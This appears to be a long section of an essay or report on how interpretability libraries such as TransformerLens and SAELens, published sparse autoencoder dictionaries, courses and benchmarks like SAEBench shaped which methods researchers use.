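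The example patches the output of a whole layer, which plain hooks handle well, so its five lines can't explain why a field would prefer one method. To reach a value inside a layer, a researcher with plain hooks has to rewrite the model's code by hand, according to the documentation for graphpatch, another patching library. HookPoints need a rewritten model too, but Nanda rewrote it once and everybody else could load the result. Nanda also gave each attention head its own index, so a researcher can pick out head 7 with one number. TransformerLens therefore saves the most work on individual heads, which make up the IOI circuit.

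nnsight is a useful comparison because it makes a wider range of experiments short. The same paper has example code for training a linear probe and for fine-tuning a model with a small add-on. If convenience were all that mattered, nnsight's users should spread their work over more methods than TransformerLens users do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't report what their users study. For their own speed tests, though, they chose activation patching on IOI sentences and called patching a standard technique. By then, patching was the normal choice even for people building an alternative to TransformerLens. That could be TransformerLens's doing, or it could be due to the earlier papers that had made patching well known.

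TransformerLens's activation names, tutorials and ready-made functions probably did more to make activation patching easier than the shorter code did. A newcomer using plain hooks has to decide which activation to replace, which run to take it from and how to score the result. These decisions are hard enough that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote a guide to them, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. With a ready-made function, the newcomer chooses only the prompts and the score.

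Tutorials then turned this into a routine. In early 2023, StefanHex published one meant to get readers doing practical research with TransformerLens in a weekend. It describes patching the residual stream as "the number 1 thing I try" with a new behaviour, followed by patching attention heads. AI agents are now taught similarly. Activation patching is "Workflow 1" in an Orchestra Research instruction file that teaches agents to use TransformerLens.

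The bias towards patching is in the functions and examples built on top of HookPoints, and those reflect the taste of the people who wrote them. Nanda calls patching "one of my favourite innovations" in the field. The HookPoints themselves don't require this bias, since a hook can read a value as easily as change it. In the demo notebook, Nanda also finds heads that continue repeated text just by reading their attention patterns.

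Published code could show how much the ready-made functions mattered. If most patching studies call them and, without giving a reason, patch one activation at a time from a clean run into a corrupted one as the functions do, the library probably shaped those studies. If most researchers wrote their own loops, the functions were a convenience for people who would have patched anyway.

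## How SAELens turned sparse autoencoder analysis into a routine

Before researchers can analyze a model with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), somebody has to train a second network, often on hundreds of millions of activations or more, whereas patching requires only a model and two prompts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, note that SAEs "can be highly expensive and difficult to train", a barrier that probing never had. Shared tools could therefore save researchers more work here than they did with patching, so SAE analysis better supports the view that tools created a default.

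SAELens appeared in 2024. *SAE Lens*, the description of its first release, lists "Make Research like Play" among the library's aims, which closely matches the aim of TransformerLens. The developer expected the library to be valuable mainly because people with little expertise could use it to train sparse autoencoders. The language model under study was always a TransformerLens model.

### Training an SAE

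The researcher first fills in a configuration. The sample run in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses activations from a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The hook point is `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the model's MLP. Anyone who has patched with TransformerLens already knows how to write that name. Each activation there contains 1,024 numbers, and the SAE will have 16,384 latents.

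SAELens streams text from Hugging Face, runs the host model on it and collects the activations at the hook point. It shuffles them in a buffer so that a training batch doesn't come from just a few documents. The sample run uses 30,000 batches of 4,096 activations, about 123 million in total. A researcher who plans several runs can save the activations to disk first, if there is room.

The SAE has two halves. An encoder turns an activation x into a list f of latent strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

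f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W terms are tables of weights, the b terms are learned offsets, and each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The function σ sets weak latents to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type that Lieberum and colleagues trained, each latent has its own threshold and counts as inactive below it. Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

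L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by λ, a penalty the researcher chooses. Older SAEs instead use an L1 penalty, which sums the latent strengths and has the side effect of shrinking them. TopK SAEs need neither penalty because they keep only the k strongest latents.

A small invented example illustrates the tradeoff between the two terms. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3.4, 3.8), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with no offsets and a threshold of 4. For each direction, it multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 3.4, 3.8 and 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 5.08. Only the third latent passes the threshold, so f = (0, 0, 5.08). The decoder returns 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.05, 4.06),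 with a squared error of 0.19.

If λ is 0.5, the loss with the single latent is 0.19 + 0.5 = 0.69. The first two latents together reproduce the activation perfectly, but having both active gives a loss of 1.0, so training favours the single latent. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.29 with the single latent and 0.20 with the pair, so training favours the pair. The researcher's choice of λ can therefore decide whether the SAE treats an activation as one concept or two, and the loss does not show which the host model uses.

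During training, SAELens logs the reconstruction error, the average number of active latents per token (L0) and the number of dead latents, which no longer activate on any text. Raising the penalty slowly at the start helps prevent dead latents. To evaluate the finished SAE, researchers can replace x with x̂ in the host model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. SAELens also has a function that uploads the SAE to Hugging Face for others to use.

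SAELens's maintainers say that one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, can usually train a decent sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a real language model within hours. They also suggest copying the settings of a published SAE. This saves beginners a lot of trial and error, but it spreads one person's choices to many projects.

Old settings can stay in use after the code they were written for has changed. Nous Research, an AI company, provides a SAELens workflow for AI agents. Its layout was updated for version 6 of the library, but the learning rate, batch size, text length and L1 penalty still match the sample configuration from the first release. That penalty is 0.00008, whereas the current SAELens guide uses 5 for the same type of SAE. SAELens has since changed how it scales the loss, so the old value probably does almost nothing to encourage sparsity. An experienced user would soon notice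 that far too many latents were active, but an agent following the instructions might not.

### Choices built into the routine

A standard SAELens run trains on a single hook point, so the SAE represents one site in one layer. This suits questions about what information is present at that site, but is less useful for studying how a model combines information across several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may spread one feature across layers, in which case separate SAEs give an incomplete picture.

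Alternatives to single-site SAEs include transcoders, which read the input to an MLP and predict its output through sparse latents, and cross-layer transcoders, which do this for many layers together. But the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them for only the two smallest of five Gemma 3 models. Single-layer SAEs need less compute, so researchers would have had a reason to prefer them even if SAELens had been designed differently.

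The routine also favours general text. The SAELens guide lists seven ready-to-train datasets from only three sources: a collection of web pages, a broad mixture called the Pile, and simple children's stories. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an SAE can't reliably learn a concept that is absent or very rare in its training data. An SAE trained on web pages may therefore work badly for studying, say, how a chat model behaves late in a long argument with a user.

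People who train their own SAEs can change the dataset with one line of code, but people who download SAEs have to accept the publisher's choice of text. Publishers can improve that choice, as McDougall and colleagues did when they adapted their SAEs for chat models using real user prompts and Gemma's replies.

Researchers usually evaluate SAEs by plotting sparsity against reconstruction quality. A new design looks better if it reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs this way while acknowledging that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Both metrics are easy to calculate for any SAE, but neither measures whether a latent matches a recognisable concept. Later benchmarks such as SAEBench added other tests.

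### Studies that became cheap

A researcher testing a new SAE variant can now keep the host model, training data and scoring code, and change only the SAE. SAELens has added several variants since its first release, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes. Dictionary design is the main topic of 28 of the 138 studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues.

Searching for latents takes even less work. With a trained SAE, a researcher can run a set of prompts about medicine and a similar set about law, then list the latents that activate on only one set. Unlike training a probe, this doesn't require specifying in advance which medical concepts to look for.

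Once researchers have found a latent, they can use it for steering, which means changing its strength to see how the model's output changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

In the example above, raising the third latent from 5.08 to 8.08 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the activation, which becomes (5.2, 6.2). If the researcher instead replaced the activation with the decoder's output, this would also introduce the SAE's reconstruction error, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the change to the latent or the error had changed the model's answer.

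SAELens makes all these experiments short enough for a student project. It is less helpful for studying why a model learned a feature during training, or how latents in ten different layers work together.

### Downloading instead of training

Training one SAE on a small model is manageable, but training a full set for a more capable model is beyond most researchers. Joseph Bloom, who started SAELens, published an early set of SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* and suggested experiments for people learning the method.

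Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, was far larger. It contains more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. For the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, it covers every layer at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Training took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Eight billion activations from a single site in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes of disk space, and the whole project stored about 200 times as much.

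Sets like this, which SAELens can load with a single call, changed the library's main purpose. The first release was meant to make training easy, but in the guide to version 6, SAELens's maintainers say they expect most users to load SAEs rather than train them. Google's download page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one part of the sequel, lists SAELens as the library to use and supplies code to copy.

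Published SAEs affect where researchers look inside a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a study that compared ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The model has 32 layers, but the study could test SAEs at only five of them because no SAEs had been published for the rest. Other methods in the comparison did not have this limit.

The influence of examples is harder to establish. The sample code on SAELens's front page loads an SAE with about 16,000 latents from the residual stream of layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B. If many researchers used this SAE without giving a reason, they might have copied the example. But layer 12 is the only layer of that model for which Lieberum and colleagues released all seven dictionary sizes, so researchers who wanted to compare sizes would have chosen that layer anyway.

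Neuronpedia removes the need to write code. Each latent has a page, called a dashboard, which shows text that activates it and usually a label written by a language model. Users can search for a concept to find latents with matching labels and, for many models, try steering on the website. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, it directed readers to a demo on Neuronpedia. A month later, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that visitors could browse more than 64 million latents from ten Gemma 3 models.

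A newcomer can find an interesting latent on Neuronpedia, load its SAE with SAELens and run an experiment the same afternoon. Most other methods are not this easy to start using, which is the best argument that these tools made SAE analysis a default. But Neuronpedia now also supports other methods, and Lin lists several that its new engine runs, including one that describes activations in ordinary language.

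### How many studies borrow a dictionary

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common borrowing is. They assigned one code to studies that use or compare existing dictionaries and whose main contribution is something other than building one. They then recorded what each study did:

| What the study did | Studies with an existing dictionary |
|---|---|
| Described latents or representations | 64 |
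| Edited a model or built a system | 55 |
| Predicted or diagnosed outcomes | 18 |
| Traced how parts of a model depend on each other | 7 |

Many studies did more than one of these things, so the numbers can't be added. At least 64 of the 138 studies (46%) must have received the code. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues doesn't give the total, which could be much higher.

Borrowing dictionaries is therefore a normal way to do SAE research, and researchers do the same with new models as dictionaries become available. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, builds on Gemma Scope 2. There are also few tracing studies, as we would expect if most available dictionaries covered one site at a time. But tracing is difficult with any tool, and some of these researchers may never have wanted to do it.

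The survey is better evidence for the influence of published dictionaries than for that of SAELens. It didn't track which software researchers used, and they can load Gemma Scope from Hugging Face with their own code. Many of these studies would probably have taken a little longer without SAELens, but many would have needed a smaller host model or a different method if the dictionaries hadn't been available.

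### An Anthropic method that needed code

JumpReLU SAEs show how much implementation matters. SAELens already included Google DeepMind's original training method, but the library's maintainers found that it worked well only with a lot of data, ideally at least 2 billion tokens. The number of active latents hardly fell for much of a run, so users could easily think something had broken.

In January 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described another way to train sparse autoencoders. Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The notes included no sample code, and few outside researchers seem to have tried the method at first. SAELens's developers added it later that year. They describe it as a bit easier to train than the original, although it has more settings, and users can now select it by changing one word in the configuration.

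The addition of Anthropic's method to SAELens is close to the before-and-after comparison needed to test a tool's influence, because the idea stayed the same and only the code changed. If papers began to use the method soon afterward, the lack of code had probably been holding researchers back. Confirming this would require counting those papers. The idea came from Anthropic, so even a clear rise would show only that the library affected when people adopted it.

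Having code for a design in SAELens was not always enough to make researchers choose it. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder design had been in the library for some time, yet many researchers seem to have preferred BatchTopK, which sets a fixed average number of active latents across a batch. SAELens's maintainers consider both designs state of the art but call BatchTopK "easy to train".

### EleutherAI's alternative

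EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed its own library differently. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the package page, explains that the library computes activations as training needs them and never stores them on disk. This lets researchers work with very large models and datasets without extra storage. But each new trial has to run the host model again, so comparing several settings takes longer.

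Storing activations is optional in SAELens too, so the two libraries are more similar than the package page's contrast suggests. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations because they wanted to train many SAEs with different sparsity levels on the same data, and calculated that keeping it for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as regenerating it.

EleutherAI's library also makes it easy to train SAEs on many layers. One of its sample commands trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on a machine with eight GPUs. But the early version supported only TopK SAEs, and its developers had no plans to add the L1 penalty because they considered it inferior. If library design influences research, EleutherAI's users probably study more layers and compare fewer types of SAE than SAELens users do. Neither library, though, would lead users to question whether they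 need an SAE.

### Version 6 and other host models

SAELens originally strengthened TransformerLens's position because every host model had to come from TransformerLens. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders* describes a separate library that also relies on TransformerLens hook points to collect activations.

SAELens no longer limits researchers to models that TransformerLens supports, as it did in 2024. They can now train SAEs on language models loaded directly from Hugging Face, although the maintainers still recommend TransformerLens where possible. Version 6, released in July 2025, separated the code for training SAEs from the code for running language models, so researchers can also train SAEs on vision models. A trained SAE accepts activations from nnsight or any other PyTorch code.

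Version 6 also removed many old options because they confused new users. One was ghost gradients, a technique for reviving dead latents. The first release, a year or so earlier, had come with advice to turn it on every time. The maintainers removed it because best practice had changed, so in this case the software followed the research. But people who had used ghost gradients only because it was in the sample code would have stopped when they upgraded, whether or not they knew why.

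## The case that papers, mentors and courses set the agenda

Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in a research update in January 2024, and Joseph Bloom soon recommended them to users of the code that became SAELens. People who doubt that tools steered interpretability think most of what the libraries contain arrived this way. In their view, researchers published striking results, mentors and courses taught the methods behind them, and programmers packaged what people already wanted to use. They think TransformerLens and SAELens may have saved a lot of work, but that most of their users would have chosen patching or SAEs anyway.

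### Patching before TransformerLens

Researchers had reason to want patching before anyone made it easy. In the late 2010s many studied language models with probes, but a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, think this weakness probably encouraged researchers to look for methods that test causes. They date the first such experiments to 2017 and 2018, and credit a 2020 study of gender bias with making the approach popular.

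In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a technique from statistics. Medical researchers can use it to separate a drug's own effect from that of the aspirin patients take for its side effects. In the paper's example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

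To find out which attention heads or neurons carry this change, Vig and colleagues kept the sentence about the nurse but gave one component the activation it has in the sentence about the man. They called the result the component's indirect effect:

indirect effect = y_patched / y_nurse − 1

In 2020, Vig and colleagues published their own code for activation patching, which they called by another name. They measured a patch's indirect effect as the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she", so a patch that doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 would have an effect of 1. They found most of the effect in a small part of the network. According to Mueller and colleagues, the study encouraged others to trace behaviours to specific components, which is also the aim of circuit research.

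In February 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues applied a similar method, causal tracing, to factual knowledge. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) explains the method's three runs. In the first, the model completes a fact correctly. In the second, it receives the same prompt with noise added to the tokens that name the subject. In the third, the prompt is still noisy, but the researchers restore the activation from the first run at one token and one layer, then check how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

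Meng and colleagues then used the method to decide where to edit a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), they report that their edits generalised best at the 18th layer, and they took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. A follow-up method edited up to 10,000 facts. Results like these would have made patching attractive even to people who had to write the code themselves.

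EasyTransformer, the first version of TransformerLens, was in use before Wang and colleagues published their study of the John and Mary task on 1 November 2022. The notes to the study's code, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, already list "ablations and patching" among the library's features. But Wang and colleagues also needed a more precise technique, so they developed path patching by generalising Vig and colleagues' work. Path patching replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from that head to the logits. This shows whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads.

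The first packaged version of TransformerLens was released on 25 December 2022, and version 1.0 on 16 January 2023, according to the release list in piwheels' *transformer-lens*. By then Vig and colleagues' paper was 32 months old. TransformerLens therefore can't be why researchers first became interested in patching, though it could be why patching became so common, since most people who learned it from tutorials entered the field after the package was released.

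### Sparse autoencoders before SAELens

SAEs also addressed an existing problem, which was that single neurons correspond poorly to recognisable concepts. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that Chris Olah's team at Anthropic ran into this problem with transformers. He credits two 2023 papers with solving it, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

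SAELens grew out of Bloom's personal research code. In the README for *MATS SAE Training*, Bloom wrote, "I wasn't planning to share this codebase initially," but had heard that others found it useful. Much of the code followed Anthropic's work. The README links to an Anthropic post about dead latents, and the page that displays each latent is Callum McDougall's reproduction of Anthropic's interface. Bloom also warned that some tutorials were poorly maintained and that the tests might not work.

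SAELens was first released as a package on 6 April 2024 and reached version 1.0 three weeks later. Its documentation still contains sentences from Bloom's README. TransformerLens had its own class for running models with SAEs, but its maintainers removed the class in version 2.0, at the end of May 2024, and moved the work to SAELens.

This history is good evidence that demand came first, because people wanted to train SAEs badly enough to use unfinished code that its author had written for private research. But many of them preferred borrowing Bloom's code to writing their own, although the papers were public. The package followed the papers by 15 months at most, so SAEs had little time to spread without it. Patching is a cleaner test because researchers had more than two years to adopt it from the papers alone.

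### Teams with their own software

If the libraries created the interest in these methods, teams that didn't depend on them should have made different choices. Anthropic had built its own tool, Garcon, by 2021. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes named points inside a model, much like the HookPoints that Nanda later wrote for TransformerLens. Anthropic used the tool for "essentially all of our interpretability work". In 2023, before SAELens existed, Anthropic published Bricken and colleagues' SAE paper.

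Google DeepMind's interpretability team works in JAX, whereas TransformerLens is a PyTorch library. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs. The team had developed its own ways to read and change activations in JAX. It followed Anthropic's updates closely and tried to replicate several ideas from them.

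The team found that one of these, ghost gradients, worked less well than resampling, an older remedy that resets dead latents. Multiplying the extra loss term by the proportion of dead latents made ghost gradients competitive, but the team kept resampling as its default. Bloom, however, recommended ghost gradients for every run. Both had tried the idea because Anthropic published it, so the research question came from Anthropic, but outside researchers inherited their setting from Bloom.

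Redwood Research built its own library for intervention experiments and ran a training programme, REMIX, in which participants did research similar to the John and Mary study. Newcomers there learned to look for circuits using software other than TransformerLens, which Redwood nevertheless recommends to outsiders who want to build on that study.

These groups are not independent. Nanda helped write the Garcon paper at Anthropic, then created TransformerLens, and later joined Google DeepMind, as did Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors. The groups' agreement may therefore reflect a few people carrying the same interests from one employer to the next, which would still favour people over software as the explanation.

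Garcon is itself a tool, which also limits what the comparison can prove. Elhage and colleagues used it to run up to millions of text examples through a model and record which tokens activated each neuron most. SAE researchers need to process activations on a similar scale, so Garcon may have made SAEs a more realistic project for Anthropic. The teams' choices are evidence against the idea that TransformerLens and SAELens started the interest in patching and SAEs, but not against the broader idea that researchers prefer methods their tools handle well.

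### Mentors, quick results and problem lists

Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people Nanda mentored. Another attraction was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that constantly talked about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified one latent. Garriga-Alonso dates the turn against SAEs to Google DeepMind's later announcement that it was stopping work on them, and mentions no change in software. But Garriga-Alonso didn't follow the 2024 excitement as it happened, and doesn't say how many SAE researchers Nanda mentored.

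The output of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, is firmer evidence. StefanHex wrote the weekend tutorial on TransformerLens as part of the winter 2022 cohort, and Bloom's SAE code took its name from the programme. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that a later MATS project added the method to SAELens. Participants in a similar programme at Anthropic led the work on the company's circuit-tracing library, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Trainees in these programmes were building the tools as well as using them, so it is hard to treat mentoring and software as separate causes.

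Some AI safety researchers suspect that companies fund interpretability because it will help them build more capable models, much as military needs helped justify spending on NASA's rockets. Others reply that people choose the field because, unlike much other work on AI alignment, it offers well-defined projects and quick results. It also teaches skills that are useful in well-paid machine learning jobs.

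These arguments are about why people enter interpretability, but the one about quick results could also explain why they choose patching. Those results are quick partly because of the software. Elhage and colleagues valued Garcon for cutting the "time to first plot" by keeping commonly used models loaded on a server. If quick results attracted people to patching, TransformerLens probably helped attract them.

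Lists of open problems raise the same difficulty. TransformerLens has included a pointer to Nanda's own list for newcomers since its first packaged version. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a later list, has a much broader group of authors, including Nanda and Bloom alongside researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities. By then the people who wrote the main libraries were openly helping to set the research agenda, so asking whether the tools or the agenda led is partly asking which of their projects had more influence.

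### What ARENA teaches

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training course whose exercises are free online. According to its outline, the 2.0 curriculum had students build a transformer, use TransformerLens to find heads that continue repeated text in a two-layer model, and then find the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small. The call for applicants to ARENA 7.0 used the same circuit as its sample material. For a final project, ARENA suggested applying the method to other circuits or improving path patching.

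*How ARENA course material gets made* is unusually direct evidence about how such topics are chosen. Its author, who wrote much of the material, looks for active areas of research that teach both theory and coding and don't need much computing power. The author also advises against starting from scratch, and prefers topics for which a working notebook already exists:

| Exercises | Source of the idea | Code the author started from |
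|---|---|---|
| John and Mary circuit | Wang and colleagues' paper | Nanda's TransformerLens demo |
| SAEs | Anthropic's work on toy models | Notebooks by Anthropic and Nanda |
| Function vectors | A paper by David Bau and colleagues | A demo for nnsight |

Function vectors are activations that make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The idea came from the paper, but the exercises' author chose the topic partly because teaching it could also introduce the nnsight software.

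The author left out a method mainly because it was no longer an active area of research, and partly because it was hard to turn into a satisfying exercise. The post calls the method causal tracing, but a footnote about Redwood's work on it suggests that the author may have meant causal scrubbing, Redwood's procedure for testing explanations of a circuit.

Other courses reuse the material with a different emphasis. In BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the introduction to TransformerLens is a core resource and the John and Mary exercises are optional. A student who does only the core work will learn the library but may not repeat its most famous patching study.

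ARENA's additions in early 2026 fit the view that courses follow research. *New ARENA material* announces exercises on linear probes, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), and the reasoning of models that think at length before answering. Most of the exercise sets replicate recent papers. Students also write their own code for attribution graphs, which map how a model's latents lead to its answer, before they use the library that builds them. If TransformerLens's ready-made functions had determined the syllabus, it would probably have changed less.

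### Who could use the methods

Supporters of the tool view can accept this chronology. They reply that a laboratory can invent a method, but a library determines whether twenty people use it or two thousand. Elhage and colleagues, for example, described Garcon's interface in detail, but the tool's roughly 1,000 lines of code depended on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so outsiders could not run it.

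The plan for Fausto Carcassi's university course, *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025), starts with a week of lectures and student presentations, partly drawn from a list of foundational papers. From the second week, groups apply existing libraries for techniques such as SAEs, activation patching and circuit identification. Papers determine what the students read, but a method with no usable code would be hard to fit into the projects.

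This reply is convincing about the number of users, but less so about why they chose patching or SAEs over other methods with usable code. Researchers could train linear probes with standard machine learning software long before either library existed, so available code alone can't explain why they would prefer an SAE.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The release dates make a before-and-after comparison possible. Suppose someone counts the share of interpretability papers that use a method, separately for outside researchers (O) and for company teams with their own software (C). If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the library's effect is:

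effect = (O_after − O_before) − (C_after − C_before)

In an invented example, the outsiders' share rises from 10% to 30% after a release, and the company teams' share rises from 40% to 50%. Excitement about the method could account for 10 points of the outsiders' rise, which leaves 10 for the library. If both shares had risen by 20 points, there would be no sign that the library had an effect. The obvious release dates to test are December 2022 for TransformerLens, April 2024 for SAELens and 29 May 2025 for Anthropic's circuit-tracing library. The last is especially useful because Anthropic introduced the method before it released the code.

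The formula's weak point is that mentoring also mostly reaches outsiders. If a large group of trainees starts SAE projects in the month that SAELens appears, the formula counts the mentor's influence as the library's. Researchers would need to record each project's supervisor as well as its library, so that they could compare students of one mentor who use different libraries, and users of one library who have different mentors. This comparison would still be imperfect, because someone who has already decided to use activation patching may pick TransformerLens for that reason.

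People on a course have less choice of software, so it would be useful to count ARENA's final projects by topic. ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 with an expanded curriculum and ended with a week of these projects. Earlier participants also had TransformerLens, so if projects moved from circuits to probes and reasoning models after the exercises changed, the course would explain the shift better than the library would.

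## The case for shared methods

People who maintain shared tools and tests want research groups to be able to use, check and build on each other's work, which is easier if the groups use the same methods. They can claim four benefits: newcomers need fewer resources to start, results are comparable, experiments are easier to repeat, and one criticism can apply to many studies at once. This third view does not depend on whether the libraries or the papers came first.

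### Cheaper starts and easier replication

A newcomer to a common method can start from someone else's working code, much as the cancer researchers Fujimura described relied on standardised packages. *Useful starting code for interpretability* lists ARENA's notebooks and several others that reproduce known results. It also covers activation steering and the tuned lens, a way of reading a model's predictions before its last layer, so newcomers can find starting code for more than patching and SAEs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that nnsight's shared servers also save researchers the cost of hosting very large models.

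nnterp's shared names make it easier to repeat an experiment on a second model. The expression `model.layers_output[5]` gets the same kind of activation from GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, even though some models return a layer's output as a plain array and others bundle it with other values. The model still runs Hugging Face's original code, whereas older versions of TransformerLens relied on rewritten models, which Dumas warns can introduce small numerical differences.

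nnterp runs tests whenever a model loads, checking among other things that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. The tests caught Hugging Face's change to Llama and Qwen layers on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks rather than guarantees, and nnterp's access to attention weights can still break if Hugging Face renames a variable.

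The nnsight project hosts tutorials that replicate results from recent papers, and readers can adapt the code to a newer model or run it on the shared servers. According to its *Paper Reproduction Tutorials*, the mlxterp library reproduces well-known studies partly to test its own code, since matching the published results suggests that the code is correct. Reproductions like these can catch coding mistakes, but they are less useful for detecting a badly designed experiment, which will give the same misleading result in every library.

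### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain why they distrusted the usual score for SAEs, reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation the model produces. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

Rewarding sparsity can also produce strange latents. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept has to activate both on text about pigs. If the mammal latent instead learns "mammal except pig", the SAE only has to activate the pig latent. Researchers call this feature absorption. Because of it, a latent for words starting with S may miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

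SAEBench therefore scores each SAE on eight metrics:

- **Loss recovered:** how well the host model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.
- **Automated interpretability:** whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it activates.
- **Sparse probing:** whether a probe can detect a labelled concept from just a few latents.
- **Feature absorption:** how often other latents take over part of a concept, as in the pig example.
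- **RAVEL:** whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others, such as its language.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge without harming unrelated knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting one concept's latents leaves the detection of other concepts intact.

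Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. After some initial setup, running all eight metrics on an SAE takes just under two hours on a gaming graphics card.

The main finding was that Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, did best on five of the eight metrics on Gemma at the usual sparsity levels. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than some rivals, so they would have ranked lower on the older score alone. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. But their lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions poorly.

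### One criticism, many studies

SAEBench became the standard benchmark for new SAE designs, so a fault in it matters to everyone who reports its scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests, including a newer version of sparse probing. Chanin helped write SAEBench and works at Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens.

The audit used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, which scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the standard setting. On Gemma, when the test deleted 50 or more latents, TPP scores fell as training went on.

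Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics. Matryoshka SAEs had won on five metrics, including these two, so that result now looks weaker, as does any other comparison that relied on them. If each paper had used its own test, someone would have had to audit every test separately.

Random variation was another problem. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. On many of the others, the best-scoring variant changed from one training run to the next. SAEBench is therefore better for separating very different designs than for guiding the small adjustments researchers often make. The newer version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of five.

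### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare different kinds of method. It includes two much-studied tasks, the John and Mary sentences and arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that researchers had hardly studied. The four main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

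One track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. MIB keeps the top-ranked connections and replaces the rest with their values from a counterfactual prompt, a changed version of the original. It then calculates:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, and "empty" means MIB keeps no connections. The formula has the same form as the patching effect in Nanda's notebook. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. MIB repeats this for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so the best possible result is 0. A second score is higher for circuits that improve the model's performance.

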